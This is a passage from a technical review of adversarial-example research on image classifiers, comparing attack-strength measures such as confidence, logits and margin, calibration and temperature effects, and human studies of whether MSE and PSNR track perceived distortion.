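fitness = misclassification − λ × max(0, ‖Δ‖ − ε)

where ε is the cap, which falls from 85 to 35 over the search, and λ the penalty for exceeding it. The tightening caused trouble when the algorithm automatically kept its best pattern from each generation, because a highly visible pattern from the start stayed in first place and blocked fainter ones. The researchers solved this by making every pattern qualify again in each generation.

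In 64 generations, the new attack cut GoogLeNet's accuracy from 69.8% to 40.6% with an average MSE below 50 on pixels from 0 to 255. EUPA needed 1,408 generations to reach 44.6%, with an MSE of 393.59. PSNR is more than 31 dB for the new attack, compared with about 22 dB for EUPA. The new attack therefore dominates EUPA on accuracy and MSE.

However, this is weak evidence that caps work better than two-objective search. Wang, Khosravy and colleagues also changed how the algorithm represents pixels, how often it mutates them and which patterns survive, and did not run a two-objective version with the same changes. A cap also gives only one compromise per run. An attacker who doesn't know in advance how much noise is acceptable would have to repeat the search with several caps, while a two-objective search finds a range of compromises in one run.

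### An attack designed to improve both measures

Dai and colleagues designed an add-on called ST to reduce the speckle that strong transfer attacks leave, without weakening the attack. ST adds a penalty for the largest pixel change, so the attack minimizes

−J(δ) + λ × ‖δ‖∞, with every pixel change within the cap

where J is the classifier's error and ‖δ‖∞ the L-infinity distance. This penalty is awkward to minimize directly, so ST replaces it with a second pattern, v, that pushes back against large pixel changes. The absolute values of v can add up to at most λ, and the pattern has most effect when it concentrates on the largest changes. Each step of the attack has two parts:

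1. ST moves the perturbation in the direction chosen by the original attack, subtracts a multiple of v, and clips the result to the cap.
2. ST updates v in response to the new perturbation and shrinks it if its absolute values exceed the limit.

The original attack still chooses its direction as usual, so ST can be added to many existing attacks. Dai and colleagues tested it on seven, using 1,000 images and a cap of 16 steps out of 255. They averaged the success rate over eight classifiers, including the one they used to make the examples. The table shows four of the seven attacks, with and without ST. FID, the Fréchet inception distance, compares the overall statistics of two sets of images, and lower is better.

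| Attack | Success rate | PSNR | LPIPS | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 31.98% → 32.31% | 28.61 → 30.61 dB | 0.155 → 0.128 | 40.89 → 42.52 |
| MI-FGSM | 42.86% → 44.19% | 26.92 → 29.48 dB | 0.289 → 0.198 | 59.85 → 57.65 |
| DIM | 57.05% → 57.20% | 26.89 → 29.08 dB | 0.296 → 0.220 | 76.38 → 71.25 |
| OPS | 96.10% → 95.66% | 26.18 → 27.00 dB | 0.293 → 0.257 | 143.21 → 136.01 |

For five of the seven attacks, ST improved the success rate and all nine image-quality measures, so the version with ST dominates the original. The exceptions are PGD, whose FID got worse, and OPS, whose success rate fell by 0.44 percentage points. The gains in image quality are much more convincing than the gains in success rate, some of which are tiny. For MI-FGSM, the change in average PSNR corresponds to a fall in MSE from about 132 to 73, while the success rate rose by 1.33 points.

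A smaller cap would also improve image quality, so the researchers checked whether ST does more than weaken the attack. They varied the cap from 2 to 32 steps and compared MI-FGSM with and without ST. At equal success rates, the ST version had better image quality throughout. They chose the penalty strength separately for each attack, which may somewhat overstate ST's advantage in the comparison at 16 steps.

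ST usually leaves the L-infinity distance unchanged because at least one pixel value still reaches the cap. Dai and colleagues think ST reduces the number of values at the cap, which would explain why PSNR improves while the distance in the penalty stays the same.

They used nine image-quality measures because they consider no single one reliable. Six compare each altered image with its original, including PSNR and LPIPS. Two score the altered image on its own, and FID compares the altered images with the originals as a set. Which attack looks stealthier can depend on the measure. Without ST, an attack called MDCSMEF beats MI-FGSM on six of the nine measures, including PSNR, but loses on the other three, including FID, where its score is almost twice as high.

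Requiring an improvement on every measure prevents researchers from picking the one that favors their attack, but it also leaves more attacks unranked. For example, MDCSMEF has nearly twice the success rate of MI-FGSM and a lower MSE, but does not dominate it when all nine measures are included. All nine are calculated by computer, and Dai and colleagues name studies with human viewers as the natural next step.

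## Ozbulak and colleagues: equal confidence, unequal strength

Researchers often call an adversarial example strong when the attacked model gives the wrong label with high confidence, and weak when the confidence is low. In *How the Softmax Output is Misleading*, Ozbulak, De Neve and Van Messem (2018) argue that confidence is a poor measure of strength. They show that adversarial images with the same confidence can have very different logits, and that an image's confidence can fall while its highest logit rises.

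### Confidence stops rising before the logits do

The researchers started with a photograph of an arctic fox from ImageNet and altered it in three ways. ResNet-50, a 50-layer image classifier, labelled all three results "radio" with a confidence of 1. The logits are approximate:

| Image | Label | Confidence | Highest logit | Second-highest logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | arctic fox | 0.99 | 20 | 5 |
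| First altered image | radio | 1 | 100 | 10 |
| Second altered image | radio | 1 | 500 | 12 |
| Third altered image | radio | 1 | 4,000 | 40 |

No genuine image in ImageNet's validation set produced a logit above about 52 on this network, and the highest for "radio" was about 23. All three altered images therefore have logits far outside the normal range, but their confidence values do not show this.

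The cause is limited numerical precision. With two classes, confidence falls short of 1 by about exp(−margin). In 32-bit arithmetic, which neural networks commonly use, the confidence rounds to exactly 1 once the margin passes about 17. The three radio images have margins of about 90, 490 and 3,960, which also exceed the 64-bit limit of about 37.

### Raising two classes at once

Confidence can also be too low. Ozbulak and colleagues altered a photograph of an apple so that the logits of two wrong classes rose together:

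| Label | Confidence | Highest logit | Second-highest | Third-highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| apple (original) | 0.95 | 19 | 16 | 4 |
| radio | 0.75 | 39 | 38 | 7 |
| radio | 0.71 | 190 | 189 | 10 |
| radio | 0.57 | 523 | 522 | 14 |

In the altered images, confidence depends almost entirely on the gap between the top two classes, because the other 998 are too far behind to affect it. Calculated from the confidence, this gap shrank from about 1.1 to 0.3, while the lead over the third class grew from 32 to 509. A ranking by confidence would put the last image at the bottom, but the researchers regard it as a strong adversarial example disguised as a weak one. An attacker who kept ten classes almost level could lower the confidence to just over 10%.

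Margin, the obvious replacement for confidence, fails here too. It measures the lead over the runner-up, so it also ranks the last image lowest.

Ozbulak and colleagues compare their method to the Carlini and Wagner attack, which they say raises the second class as well. The comparison is doubtful, because that attack's penalty shrinks when the second class's logit falls. Its high-margin examples normally show very high confidence, as they did in DEEPSEC.

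### The transfer experiment

To find out whether different logits make a practical difference, Ozbulak and colleagues tested transfer, meaning whether an adversarial image made for one classifier also fools others. They chose 2,500 ImageNet photographs that AlexNet, VGG-16 and ResNet-50 all labelled correctly. For each photograph and each classifier, they made one adversarial example that raised a single class and another that raised two. Each attack ran for about 500 steps. In the two-class version, every step gave more weight to whichever class was behind. After each step, they recorded the highest logit, the confidence and whether the image also fooled the other two classifiers.

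For single-class examples made on VGG-16 and tested on ResNet-50, confidence reached 100% almost immediately, but most of the rise in the transfer rate came later. For the two-class examples, confidence stayed near 60% as the transfer rate climbed. The other pairs of classifiers gave similar results. Logits followed the transfer rate more closely than confidence did, but the researchers advise against relying on logits alone, because they are much smaller when an attack raises several classes.

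The study's design partly explains the shape of the curves. The researchers dropped every example that never transferred, between 200 and 500 for each pair of classifiers, so all the curves end at 100%. With those examples included, they would end between 80% and 92%. The flat line near 60% is also partly a result of the design, since the two-class attack keeps confidence between 50% and 100%. The flat line shows that an attacker can make low-confidence images that transfer well, but not that ordinary attacks produce them.

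More seriously, the experiment did not control the size of the perturbation. Later steps generally change the image more, and Szegedy and colleagues had already found that larger perturbations transfer better. The rise in transfer may therefore come from extra distortion as much as from higher logits. The researchers say that adding a distance term would leave their results for logits and confidence unchanged, but they give no data for this. The experiment shows that transfer can improve while confidence stays constant, but not that the image with higher logits is stronger when two images have equal MSE and equal confidence. Testing that would require a fixed cap on MSE.

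### The same image on a rescaled model

Rescaling a model's logits changes its confidence but not the image, the predicted label or the MSE. If a two-class model's logits differ by 2, multiplying both by 3 raises the confidence from 0.88 to 0.998.

Engineers usually do this with a temperature T, which divides the logits before the softmax:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

A temperature below 1 raises confidence, and one above 1 lowers it. Multiplying the logits by 3 is the same as setting the temperature to 1/3.

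Raina, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness*, show how far temperature alone can shift confidence. Their text classifier sorts film reviews into positive and negative, but its softmax works the same way as an image classifier's. Its average confidence on unaltered reviews was 97.08%. Changing only the temperature moved this to 99.98% or to 50.00%, while accuracy stayed at 88.96%. Some training methods had a similar effect by accident. Normalizing gradients during training, for example, raised average confidence to 99.96%.

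Defensive distillation is a well-known case of very large logits in image classification. Carlini and Wagner (2016) explain in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples* that training pushes the probability of the correct class towards 1 even though the logits are divided by T, so the network learns logits about T times larger.

Large logits also interfere with the search for adversarial examples. Once the probabilities saturate, their gradients are almost zero and provide little to guide an attack. Defensive distillation at T = 100 had cut the success rate of JSMA, which changes a few influential pixels, to 0.45%. Carlini and Wagner divided the logits by T again, used the gradients of the resulting probabilities and simplified the choice of pixels. On the distilled network, their version succeeded on 96.4% of digits, changing 36 pixels on average, compared with 86% and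 45 pixels on an ordinary network.

Rescaling a model can thus make attacks fail more often and make the successful ones look more confident. When Raina and colleagues made their film-review classifier overconfident, its accuracy under one word-replacement attack rose from 20.4% to 59.3%. Most of this apparent gain disappeared once they corrected the temperature.

The same problem may affect a more recent result. In *Exploring the Impact of Temperature Scaling in Softmax for Classification*, Xuan, Yang and Li (2025) trained a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 at a temperature of 100 and tested it at 1. With changes of up to 8/255 per pixel value, its accuracy under PGD was 94.3%, compared with zero for a network trained at the usual temperature. Under the Carlini and Wagner attack, the higher training temperature raised accuracy only from 19.2% to 37.3%. The researchers present these gains as greater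 robustness, but the gap between the two attacks is what one would expect if large logits had disabled PGD, which follows the gradient of a probability-based loss. No robust accuracy in VanillaBench exceeded 64% at the same cap, even for models designed to resist attack.

### What calibration can fix

A classifier is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. Out of 100 predictions with 80% confidence, about 80 should be correct. The usual measure, expected calibration error, sorts predictions into bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighted by the number of predictions in each bin. If half the predictions have 95% confidence but 85% accuracy, and the other half have 60% confidence and 58% accuracy, the error is 6 percentage points.

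Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, found that large networks tend to be overconfident. Once a network classifies nearly all its training images correctly, it can still reduce its training loss by becoming more confident. A 110-layer ResNet had a calibration error of 16.5% on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes. Dividing the network's logits by a single temperature, chosen on held-out images, reduced the error to 1.3% without changing any predicted label.

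*Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) describes temperature scaling as removing a major confounder from comparisons of model calibration, and the same reasoning applies to comparing attacks.

 

In *Built-in Vulnerabilities to Imperceptible Adversarial Perturbations*, Tanay, Andrews and Griffin (2018) set each network's temperature before measuring attacks so that its median confidence on test images was 95%, where it had typically been closer to 100%. They then changed images until the target class reached 95% confidence and compared the distortion this took. For a network that reads house numbers, the median L2 distance was 1.5. After they secretly altered the network to make it vulnerable, the distance was 0.067, which corresponds to an MSE about 500 times smaller. Accuracy on ordinary images was 92.0% in both cases.

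Calibration doesn't make confidence meaningful on adversarial images. A model misclassifies every successful adversarial example, so its accuracy on them is zero, whatever its confidence. A temperature chosen on ordinary photographs can put two models' confidences on a similar scale, but it can't correct this gap between confidence and accuracy.

### Attacks that change only the confidence

An attacker can also change a classifier's confidence without changing the label it predicts. Obadinma, Zhu and Guo (2024), in *Calibration Attacks*, did this to a ResNet-50 that classified 88.1% of CIFAR-100 images correctly both before and after the attacks. Its average confidence was initially 91.6%. One attack reduced the predicted class's lead as far as possible without letting another class overtake it, which lowered average confidence to 46.5%. Another raised the predicted class's probability, which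 increased average confidence to 99.6%.

For images that started near 90% confidence, the attack needed an average of 36.5 queries to raise confidence to 99.0%, but only 8.5 to lower it to 77.9%. The softmax formula helps to explain the difference. With two classes, the margin between the logits must grow by about 2.4 for the rise but shrink by only about 0.9 for the fall.

These attacks have a success rate of zero by the usual definition, but they could still do damage. Lowering confidence could send many correct decisions to a human for review, and raising it could let a doubtful decision skip review.

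### High logits can reveal an attack

MSE is meant to measure how well a change hides from people, but a defender can also look for signs of an attack in the classifier's outputs. The same three researchers who studied the radio images proposed a simple test in *Not All Adversarial Examples Require a Complex Defense*. For each class, they took the logits of correctly classified training images and set a threshold at

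Q₃ + k × (Q₃ − Q₁)

where Q₁ and Q₃ are the values below which 25% and 75% of the logits fall. The test flags any image with a higher logit. If Q₁ were 15 and Q₃ were 19, for example, a k of 3.9 would put the threshold at 34.6. With k = 3, the test wrongly flagged at most 0.07% of genuine images across five networks. For ResNet-50 on ImageNet, k = 3.9 was enough to avoid flagging any.

Radio images with logits of 100 or more would probably fail such a test, including the two-class images with logits of 190 and 523. The higher logits would have increased the attacker's risk of detection without increasing the classifier's confidence.

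Ozbulak and colleagues also report that the test covers between 26% and 89% of the adversarial space, depending on the network. These figures give the share of the range between zero and the highest adversarial logit that lies above the threshold. They are not detection rates, because real attacks need not spread evenly over that range. The researchers acknowledge that an attacker who knows about the test can cap the logits. Doing so need not lower confidence much. A "radio" logit of 23, which a genuine image reached, would give a confidence above 99.99% even if all 999 other classes had logits of 5.

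Calibration attacks are also harder for some detectors to spot. Obadinma and colleagues tested a detector called SpectralDefense on CIFAR-100. It perfectly separated genuine images from those altered by an ordinary query-based attack, scoring 100 on a scale where 50 is guessing. Its score fell to 70.5 against query-based attacks that only lowered the classifier's confidence and to 52.3 against those that only raised it. On traffic signs, however, the detector still scored 99 against a gradient-based attack that raised confidence.

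### When confidence is the right measure

Some systems act on a prediction only if its confidence is high enough. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues give the example of a medical system that passes uncertain diagnoses to a doctor. Against a system with a 90% threshold, the radio image with 57% confidence would fail, however well it transferred. The attacker therefore needs enough confidence to clear the threshold, but a rise from 95% to 99.9% would make no difference.

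Confidence is also informative within a single model, as long as it stays well below 100%. It always ranks images in the same order as margin when there are two classes, and usually does when there are more, unless several classes are close together. Carlini and Wagner's transfer tests showed that a larger margin can help an attack fool other models, so a rise in confidence from 60% to 95% on one model may well indicate a stronger example. Differences beyond the third decimal place, like those that separated the leaders of the 2022 face recognition contest, are much weaker evidence of strength.

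### Alternatives to confidence

One alternative is the lead over the true class, which is the highest logit among the wrong classes minus the true class's logit. Raising the logit of a second wrong class therefore doesn't reduce it. *Fast and Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with Minimum-Margin Attack* (2022) uses this difference to identify the most adversarial version of an image. The lead doesn't saturate, but scaling up the logits still increases it.

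Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, remove the effect of scale by dividing the lead by another difference between logits:

ratio = (highest wrong-class logit − true-class logit) / (highest logit − third-highest logit)

The table applies these measures to the invented panda that a classifier with three classes labels "gibbon":

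| Case | Logits for panda, gibbon, nematode | Confidence | Margin | Lead over panda | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 2, 5, 1 | 93.6% | 3 | 3 | 0.75 |
| Same image, logits doubled | 4, 10, 2 | 99.7% | 6 | 6 | 0.75 |
| Gibbon raised | 2, 8, 1 | 99.7% | 6 | 6 | 0.86 |
| Gibbon and nematode raised | 2, 8, 7.5 | 62.2% | 0.5 | 6 | 1.00 |

Only the ratio distinguishes doubling the logits from raising the gibbon logit, and it doesn't penalize the image for its high nematode logit. But with three classes it can't rise above 1, so it saturates too. Croce and Hein designed it to guide an attack's search, not to rank finished images, and it guides the search well. Across 43 defended models, average accuracy under their APGD attack was 54.0% with a probability-based loss, 49.5% with the plain difference of logits and 48.5% with the ratio. They included the ratio in AutoAttack, which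 they introduced in the same paper.

Transfer rate measures how many other models an image fools. Another measure, which DEEPSEC also recorded, is how many images keep their wrong label after blurring or compression. Multiplying a model's logits changes neither measure. Both depend on which models or image processing the researcher chooses, though, and both probably favour larger perturbations, so a fair comparison would hold MSE constant.

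Benchmarks in 2025 and 2026 still mostly count wrong labels under a fixed cap on perturbation size. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) measures robustness with FGSM and PGD and compares the results with AutoAttack's. It calls AutoAttack an important benchmark but notes criticism that its perturbations are easy to detect. Counting wrong labels avoids the problems with confidence but doesn't show whether an attack is stealthy.

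Models that answer in text may not return a class probability. The 2026 contest on driving scenes instead graded each answer's degree of error from 0 to 100. Such models compute softmax probabilities for each next token, but a confidence score built from these would depend on temperature in the same way.

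## Fezza and colleagues: a study in which squared error tracked human ratings

Ranking attacks by MSE assumes that an image with a low MSE looks unaltered to a person. In *Perceptual Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks for CNN-based Image Classification*, Fezza, Bakhti and colleagues (2019) tested this by asking people to rate adversarial images and comparing the ratings with L2 distance, PSNR and 16 other measures. The order L2 distance gave the images agreed with the ratings about as well as the order given by nearly every other measure, although the researchers concluded that L2 distance and similar measures are unsuitable.

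### The experiment

The researchers chose 12 ImageNet photographs with varied textures and colours and cropped them to 299 by 299 pixels, the input size of Inception v3, the classifier they attacked. They ran six attacks on each photograph: FGSM, BIM, PGD, DeepFool, the Carlini and Wagner attack, and MIM, a version of BIM with momentum. They ran each attack at five strengths, producing 360 adversarial images. The distortion ranged from invisible to severe, and FGSM's largest step was 200 times its smallest.

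Eighteen volunteers aged 21 to 54 rated the images in a laboratory with controlled lighting. The original was always on the left of the screen and the adversarial image on the right, and the viewers knew this. They rated the damage on a standard five-point scale:

- 5: imperceptible
- 4: perceptible, but not annoying
- 3: slightly annoying
- 2: annoying
- 1: very annoying

An image's score is the average of its 18 ratings.

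### Pearson and Spearman correlation

Pearson correlation measures how closely two sets of numbers follow a straight line. For a measure x and ratings y, with averages x̄ and ȳ, it is

r = Σ(xᵢ − x̄)(yᵢ − ȳ) / √(Σ(xᵢ − x̄)² × Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)²)

It runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means no linear relationship. Spearman correlation applies the same formula to ranks, so it depends only on the order of the images. Four invented images show the difference:

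| | MSE | Root-mean-square distortion | PSNR | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image 1 | 1 | 1 | 48.1 dB | 5 |
| Image 2 | 10 | 3.2 | 38.1 dB | 4 |
| Image 3 | 100 | 10 | 28.1 dB | 3 |
| Image 4 | 1,000 | 31.6 | 18.1 dB | 2 |
| Pearson correlation with rating | −0.82 | −0.91 | 1 | |
| Spearman correlation with rating | −1 | −1 | 1 | |

All three measures rank the images correctly, so their Spearman correlations with the ratings are either 1 or -1. The Pearson correlations differ because only PSNR falls in equal steps, as the ratings do. L2 distance would have the same correlations as root-mean-square distortion, since it is a constant multiple of it at a fixed image size.

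### How L2 distance compared with its rivals

The table shows six of the 18 measures, without the signs. MAD ("most apparent distortion") is a quality measure that treats faint and obvious damage differently.

| Measure | Pearson | Spearman |
|---|---|---|
| MAD | 0.977 | 0.973 |
| PSNR | 0.962 | 0.958 |
| L2 distance | 0.914 | 0.958 |
| SSIM | 0.936 | 0.939 |
| L0 distance | 0.885 | 0.915 |
| L-infinity distance | 0.517 | 0.645 |

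PSNR and L2 distance have the same Spearman correlation because they always rank images of the same size in the same order of stealth.

The Pearson correlations for PSNR and L2 distance differ even though Fezza and colleagues first fitted a five-parameter curve to each measure to allow for nonlinear relationships. At a fixed image size, PSNR is an exact function of L2 distance, so a flexible enough curve would have given both the same correlation. The gap between 0.962 and 0.914 therefore comes from the choice of curve, not from extra information in PSNR.

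The paper's abstract states that Lp norms, the family that includes L0, L2 and L-infinity distance, "do not correlate with human judgment". This is hard to reconcile with the paper's table. The results section describes L2 distance as acceptable but places it below the study's 15 quality measures. In the table, however, L2 distance has a higher Spearman correlation with human ratings than 13 of those 15, the same correlation as PSNR and a lower one than only MAD. Its Pearson correlation is higher than those of seven measures.

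The criticism fits L-infinity distance much better. *Hide and Seek* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2022) gives an example of how this measure can mislead. In its tests, the Carlini and Wagner attack had a slightly larger average L-infinity distance than FGSM but a much smaller average MSE (3.7 against 59.2).

In the same tests, PSNR and MSE ranked two attacks differently, even though they always rank single images of the same size the same way. SmoothFool, which makes smooth perturbations, had a worse average MSE than FGSM (65.3 against 59.2) but a better average PSNR (34.4 against 30.4 dB). A few badly distorted images can dominate an average MSE, while the logarithm in PSNR limits their influence.

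### Why the correlations were so high

The wide range of strengths made the images easy to rank. Almost any measure of size can tell an invisible perturbation from one that covers the picture in noise. The effect on correlation can be estimated from the typical error in predicting a rating. If the predicted ratings have variance V and the errors have a root-mean-square size of e, the correlation is roughly

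√(V / (V + e²))

For PSNR, Fezza and colleagues report an error of 0.357 of a grade. If the predicted ratings were spread evenly from 1 to 5, V would be 1.33 and the correlation about 0.96, close to the published figure. The same error would give a correlation of only 0.63 if the predictions were spread evenly from 4 to 5. The error may be smaller near the top of the scale because no rating can exceed 5, but the correlation would probably still fall considerably.

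The six attacks were also much alike. All follow the classifier's gradients and tend to spread noise-like changes over the picture, and none moved objects, shifted colours or pasted in a patch. When the damage is all of one general kind, a measure only has to reflect how much of it there is.

Finally, the study used only 12 original photographs. MSE is the same whether a given change falls on grass or on clear sky, and a study needs many different pictures to find out how much this matters. The researchers chose varied pictures, but the effect of differences between only 12 could easily be lost among such large differences in strength.

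### PSNR on 24 kinds of damage

If PSNR did well because the damage was all noise, it should do worse when the kinds of damage vary. General research on image quality offers a test of this. *Image database TID2013* (Ponomarenko, Jin and colleagues, 2015) describes a collection of 3,000 images, made by damaging each of 25 originals in 24 ways at five levels. Viewers saw an original with two damaged versions and chose the version closer to it, making 524,340 choices across 971 sessions.

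The table gives Spearman correlations with the viewers' choices. The measure FSIMc compares features such as edges and takes colour into account.

| Kinds of damage | PSNR | SSIM | FSIMc |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple: one type of noise, blur and JPEG compression | 0.913 | 0.837 | 0.947 |
| Noise: various types, plus blur and denoising | 0.822 | 0.757 | 0.902 |
| Exotic: transmission errors, contrast changes and others | 0.597 | 0.632 | 0.841 |
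| Colour: saturation changes, colour fringes and others | 0.539 | 0.506 | 0.775 |
| All 24 | 0.640 | 0.637 | 0.851 |

PSNR does well on simple damage and fairly well on noise, but much worse on the full set. A version of PSNR that takes more account of colour reaches 0.687 on the full set, which agrees with the 0.69 on the database's official page, *TAMPERE IMAGE DATABASE 2013 TID2013, version 1.0*. FSIMc does far better than PSNR on the full set, but it scored 0.944 on the 2019 adversarial images, slightly below L2 distance. SSIM is no better than PSNR on the full set, so replacing MSE with a measure designed around human vision does not always help.

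PSNR fails partly because MSE squares each difference and so ignores its direction, whereas viewers preferred pictures with increased contrast to pictures with reduced contrast. PSNR also fails on "comfort noise", which reverses the fine grain of a picture so that slightly light specks become slightly dark. This can change many pixel values while leaving the texture looking much the same.

TID2013 is a particularly hard test for PSNR. Ponomarenko and colleagues adjusted each kind of damage to reach about 33, 30, 27, 24 and 21 dB, so at any one level, 24 very different versions of an image have almost the same PSNR. The whole range is 12 dB, or a factor of 16 in MSE, while the FGSM steps in the 2019 study covered a factor of up to 40,000. This difference probably explains part of the gap between 0.958 for adversarial images and 0.822 for the noise group.

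Other databases fit the same pattern. PSNR's Spearman correlation is 0.873 on LIVE, which has five kinds of damage, and 0.810 on CSIQ, which has six. On PIPAL, which has 40 and includes the output of image-restoration software, it is only 0.255. However, the databases also differ in other ways. Athar and Wang (2019) note in *A Comprehensive Performance Evaluation of Image Quality Assessment Algorithms* that researchers usually choose the pictures and levels of damage ad hoc, and that a measure's performance can therefore vary widely between databases.

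### A larger test on adversarial images

The figures for LIVE, CSIQ and PIPAL come from a 2024 study that also repeated the comparison on many more adversarial images. Liu, Zhou and colleagues, in *Stealthiness Assessment of Adversarial Perturbation*, made 10,586 of them from 400 photographs. Their 12 attacks included some that change scattered pixels or square blocks, and others that use a generative model to produce the perturbation. Sixty people took part, and 15 of them rated each image. The table compares the Spearman correlations in the two studies:

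| Measure | Fezza and colleagues | Liu, Zhou and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| MAD | 0.973 | 0.868 |
| PSNR | 0.958 | 0.885 |
| L2 distance | 0.958 | 0.885 |
| SSIM | 0.939 | 0.827 |
| L0 distance | 0.915 | 0.182 |
| L-infinity distance | 0.645 | 0.657 |

L0 distance's correlation with human ratings fell from 0.915 to 0.182. Counting changed pixels works tolerably when all the attacks add similar noise, but not when some make a few large changes. The correlations for PSNR and L2 distance fell far less and overtook MAD's, which suggests that MAD's small lead in 2019 depended on the choice of images.

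PSNR still ranks some images from different attacks in the wrong order. In one example, viewers gave an FGSM image with a PSNR of 28.35 dB a score of 0.33 out of 1. They gave a better score, 0.58, to an image from GUAP, an attack that can also warp the picture. The GUAP image had a lower PSNR, 27.36 dB, which corresponds to about 26% more MSE.

Liu, Zhou and colleagues also trained a neural network, A2SM, to predict the ratings, and it reached a Spearman correlation of 0.978 on images not used in training. When they trained it on TID2013 instead, its correlation on the adversarial images was 0.875, no better than that of PSNR. The network can itself be attacked, since adding a faint perturbation raised its scores by between 0.09 and 0.20 on average. The researchers therefore advise against using it to guide attacks, and recommend making adversarial images with traditional measures and scoring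 the finished images with a trained one.

### Ranking damage and finding the threshold

An attacker who wants to escape notice needs to know how much change a viewer will miss. Correlation doesn't show this, because a measure could rank all 360 images perfectly whether people began to notice changes at an MSE of 2 or of 50.

The five-point scale also gives little information about the threshold at which viewers notice a change. Only the step from 5 to 4 concerns whether a viewer sees the change, and the lower grades describe how annoying it is. Fezza and colleagues found that an unusually large number of images scored between 4.5 and 5, mainly because DeepFool's changes were often undetectable. But an average of 4.5 could mean that nine viewers saw nothing and the other nine saw a change that didn't bother them. Such an image is not well hidden, yet it falls in the same group as one whose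 change nobody notices.

TID2013 shows that PSNR can track viewers' scores poorly when the damage is slight. Ponomarenko and colleagues divided the images into three equal groups by score. PSNR's Spearman correlation with the scores was 0.538 in the worst third, 0.264 in the middle third and 0.125 in the best. Dividing the images this way narrows the range of scores in each group, which lowers all three correlations. In the best third, many changes were also practically invisible, so viewers who had to pick the better of two such images were often guessing.

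The faintest distortions in TID2013, with a PSNR of about 33 dB, are strong compared with those from some attacks. Liu, Li and colleagues measured an average PSNR of 32.8 dB for PGD with changes to pixel values capped at 8 out of 255, and 44.3 dB for the Carlini and Wagner attack. They also collected more than 30,000 human annotations of images from 20 attacks, half of them backdoor attacks, and found that most of the attacks made changes people could see.

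Liu, Zhou and colleagues used a finer scale, which separates images with faint changes that the older scale would treat as equal. Viewers first had five seconds to spot a difference. If they saw none, they looked at a map of the pixel differences, amplified 5 to 20 times, and the image scored higher the more amplification they needed. The upper part of this scale therefore measures the size of the pixel differences, as PSNR does, rather than what people see in the picture itself, so some of PSNR's agreement with these ratings comes from how the scale was designed.

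A direct test would be to increase a perturbation until viewers just notice it, then record the MSE. Sen and colleagues did something close to this in the study described next.

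## Sen and colleagues: equally noticeable changes with very different errors

In *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?* (2019), Sen, Zhu and colleagues asked people to strengthen a change to a picture until they could just see it. The size of the just-visible change depended heavily on the kind of change. On a photograph of a macaw, the typical participant noticed one pattern at an MSE of about 4 and another only at 72.

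### The logic of the test

L2 and L-infinity distance are both pixel norms, or Lp norms. For a perturbation with pixel differences dᵢ, the general formula is

p-norm = (Σ |dᵢ|^p)^(1/p)

Setting p to 2 gives L2 distance. As p grows, the largest differences count for more, and L-infinity distance is the limiting case.

If one of these norms measured visibility, each picture would have a threshold, and a typical viewer would miss every change below it and notice every change above it. All just noticeable changes to the same picture would then have the same norm. If two such changes have clearly different L2 distances, neither L2 distance nor MSE measures visibility. This test doesn't require knowing the threshold in advance.

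Sen and colleagues had practical reasons to run their study. Of 32 papers they surveyed, 27 used pixel norms in attacks, all with over 100 citations. Half of these 27 used norms because other papers did, a fifth assumed without evidence that norms match human perception, and the rest gave no justification.

### The experiment

The researchers used three ImageNet photographs, of a panda, a macaw and a cat, resized to 299 by 299 pixels. Each has 268,203 pixel values. For each photograph, they prepared ten patterns of change that a participant could strengthen step by step.

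Two of the patterns came from attacks on the classifier Inception v3, one by FGSM and one by PGD. Sen and colleagues designed the other eight themselves. In these, every affected value moves by the same number of steps, up if it starts below 128 and down otherwise. The patterns change 1, 288, 30,603 or all 268,203 values. Some affect only the red channel and others all three colours, and the changes are scattered, in a central block or around the animal's eyes.

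Participants started from the original picture. The right arrow key strengthened the change, and the left arrow key weakened it. They submitted the picture when it looked just noticeably different, and could go back to the original at any time. If they still saw no difference after 128 steps of a designed pattern, they could give up.

The researchers recruited 68 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs. Four of the 34 trials tested attention by keeping the picture the same until the 20th key press, when heavy noise appeared. The analysis includes only the 42 participants who stopped between the 18th and 22nd key presses in all four.

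### The thresholds in MSE

On the macaw image, participants noticed the PGD noise at a median L2 distance of about 1,049, and an equal shift of every value towards mid-grey at about 4,402. Squaring these distances and dividing by the image's 268,203 values gives MSEs of 4.1 and 72, so the shift towards grey needed nearly 18 times the MSE to become noticeable.

At an MSE of 20, a typical participant would therefore see the PGD noise but miss the shift towards grey. Judged by MSE, PGD noise at 10 would also count as stealthier than a grey shift at 60, even though a typical participant would notice only the noise.

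The table converts more of the published medians into MSE, with pixels from 0 to 255:

| Picture | Change | Median change per affected value when noticed | MSE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Macaw | PGD noise | about 2 steps (root mean square) | 4.1 |
| Macaw | All values towards mid-grey | 8.5 steps | 72 |
| Panda | FGSM noise | about 4 steps | 16 |
| Panda | All values towards mid-grey | 9.5 steps | 90 |
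| Panda | Central block of 101 by 101 pixels | 6 steps | 4.1 |
| Panda | 288 scattered red values | 57.5 steps | 3.6 |
| Panda | All three colours of 96 scattered pixels | 31 steps | 1.0 |
| Cat | 288 scattered red values | 62 steps | 4.1 |
| Cat | 288 red values around the eyes | 37 steps | 1.5 |
| Cat | Central block of 8 by 12 pixels | 35 steps | 1.3 |
| Cat | Central block of 101 by 101 pixels | 12 steps | 16 |

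On the panda image alone, the MSE of just-noticeable changes ranges from 1 to 90. An MSE cap low enough to exclude all of these changes would also exclude many that nobody would see.

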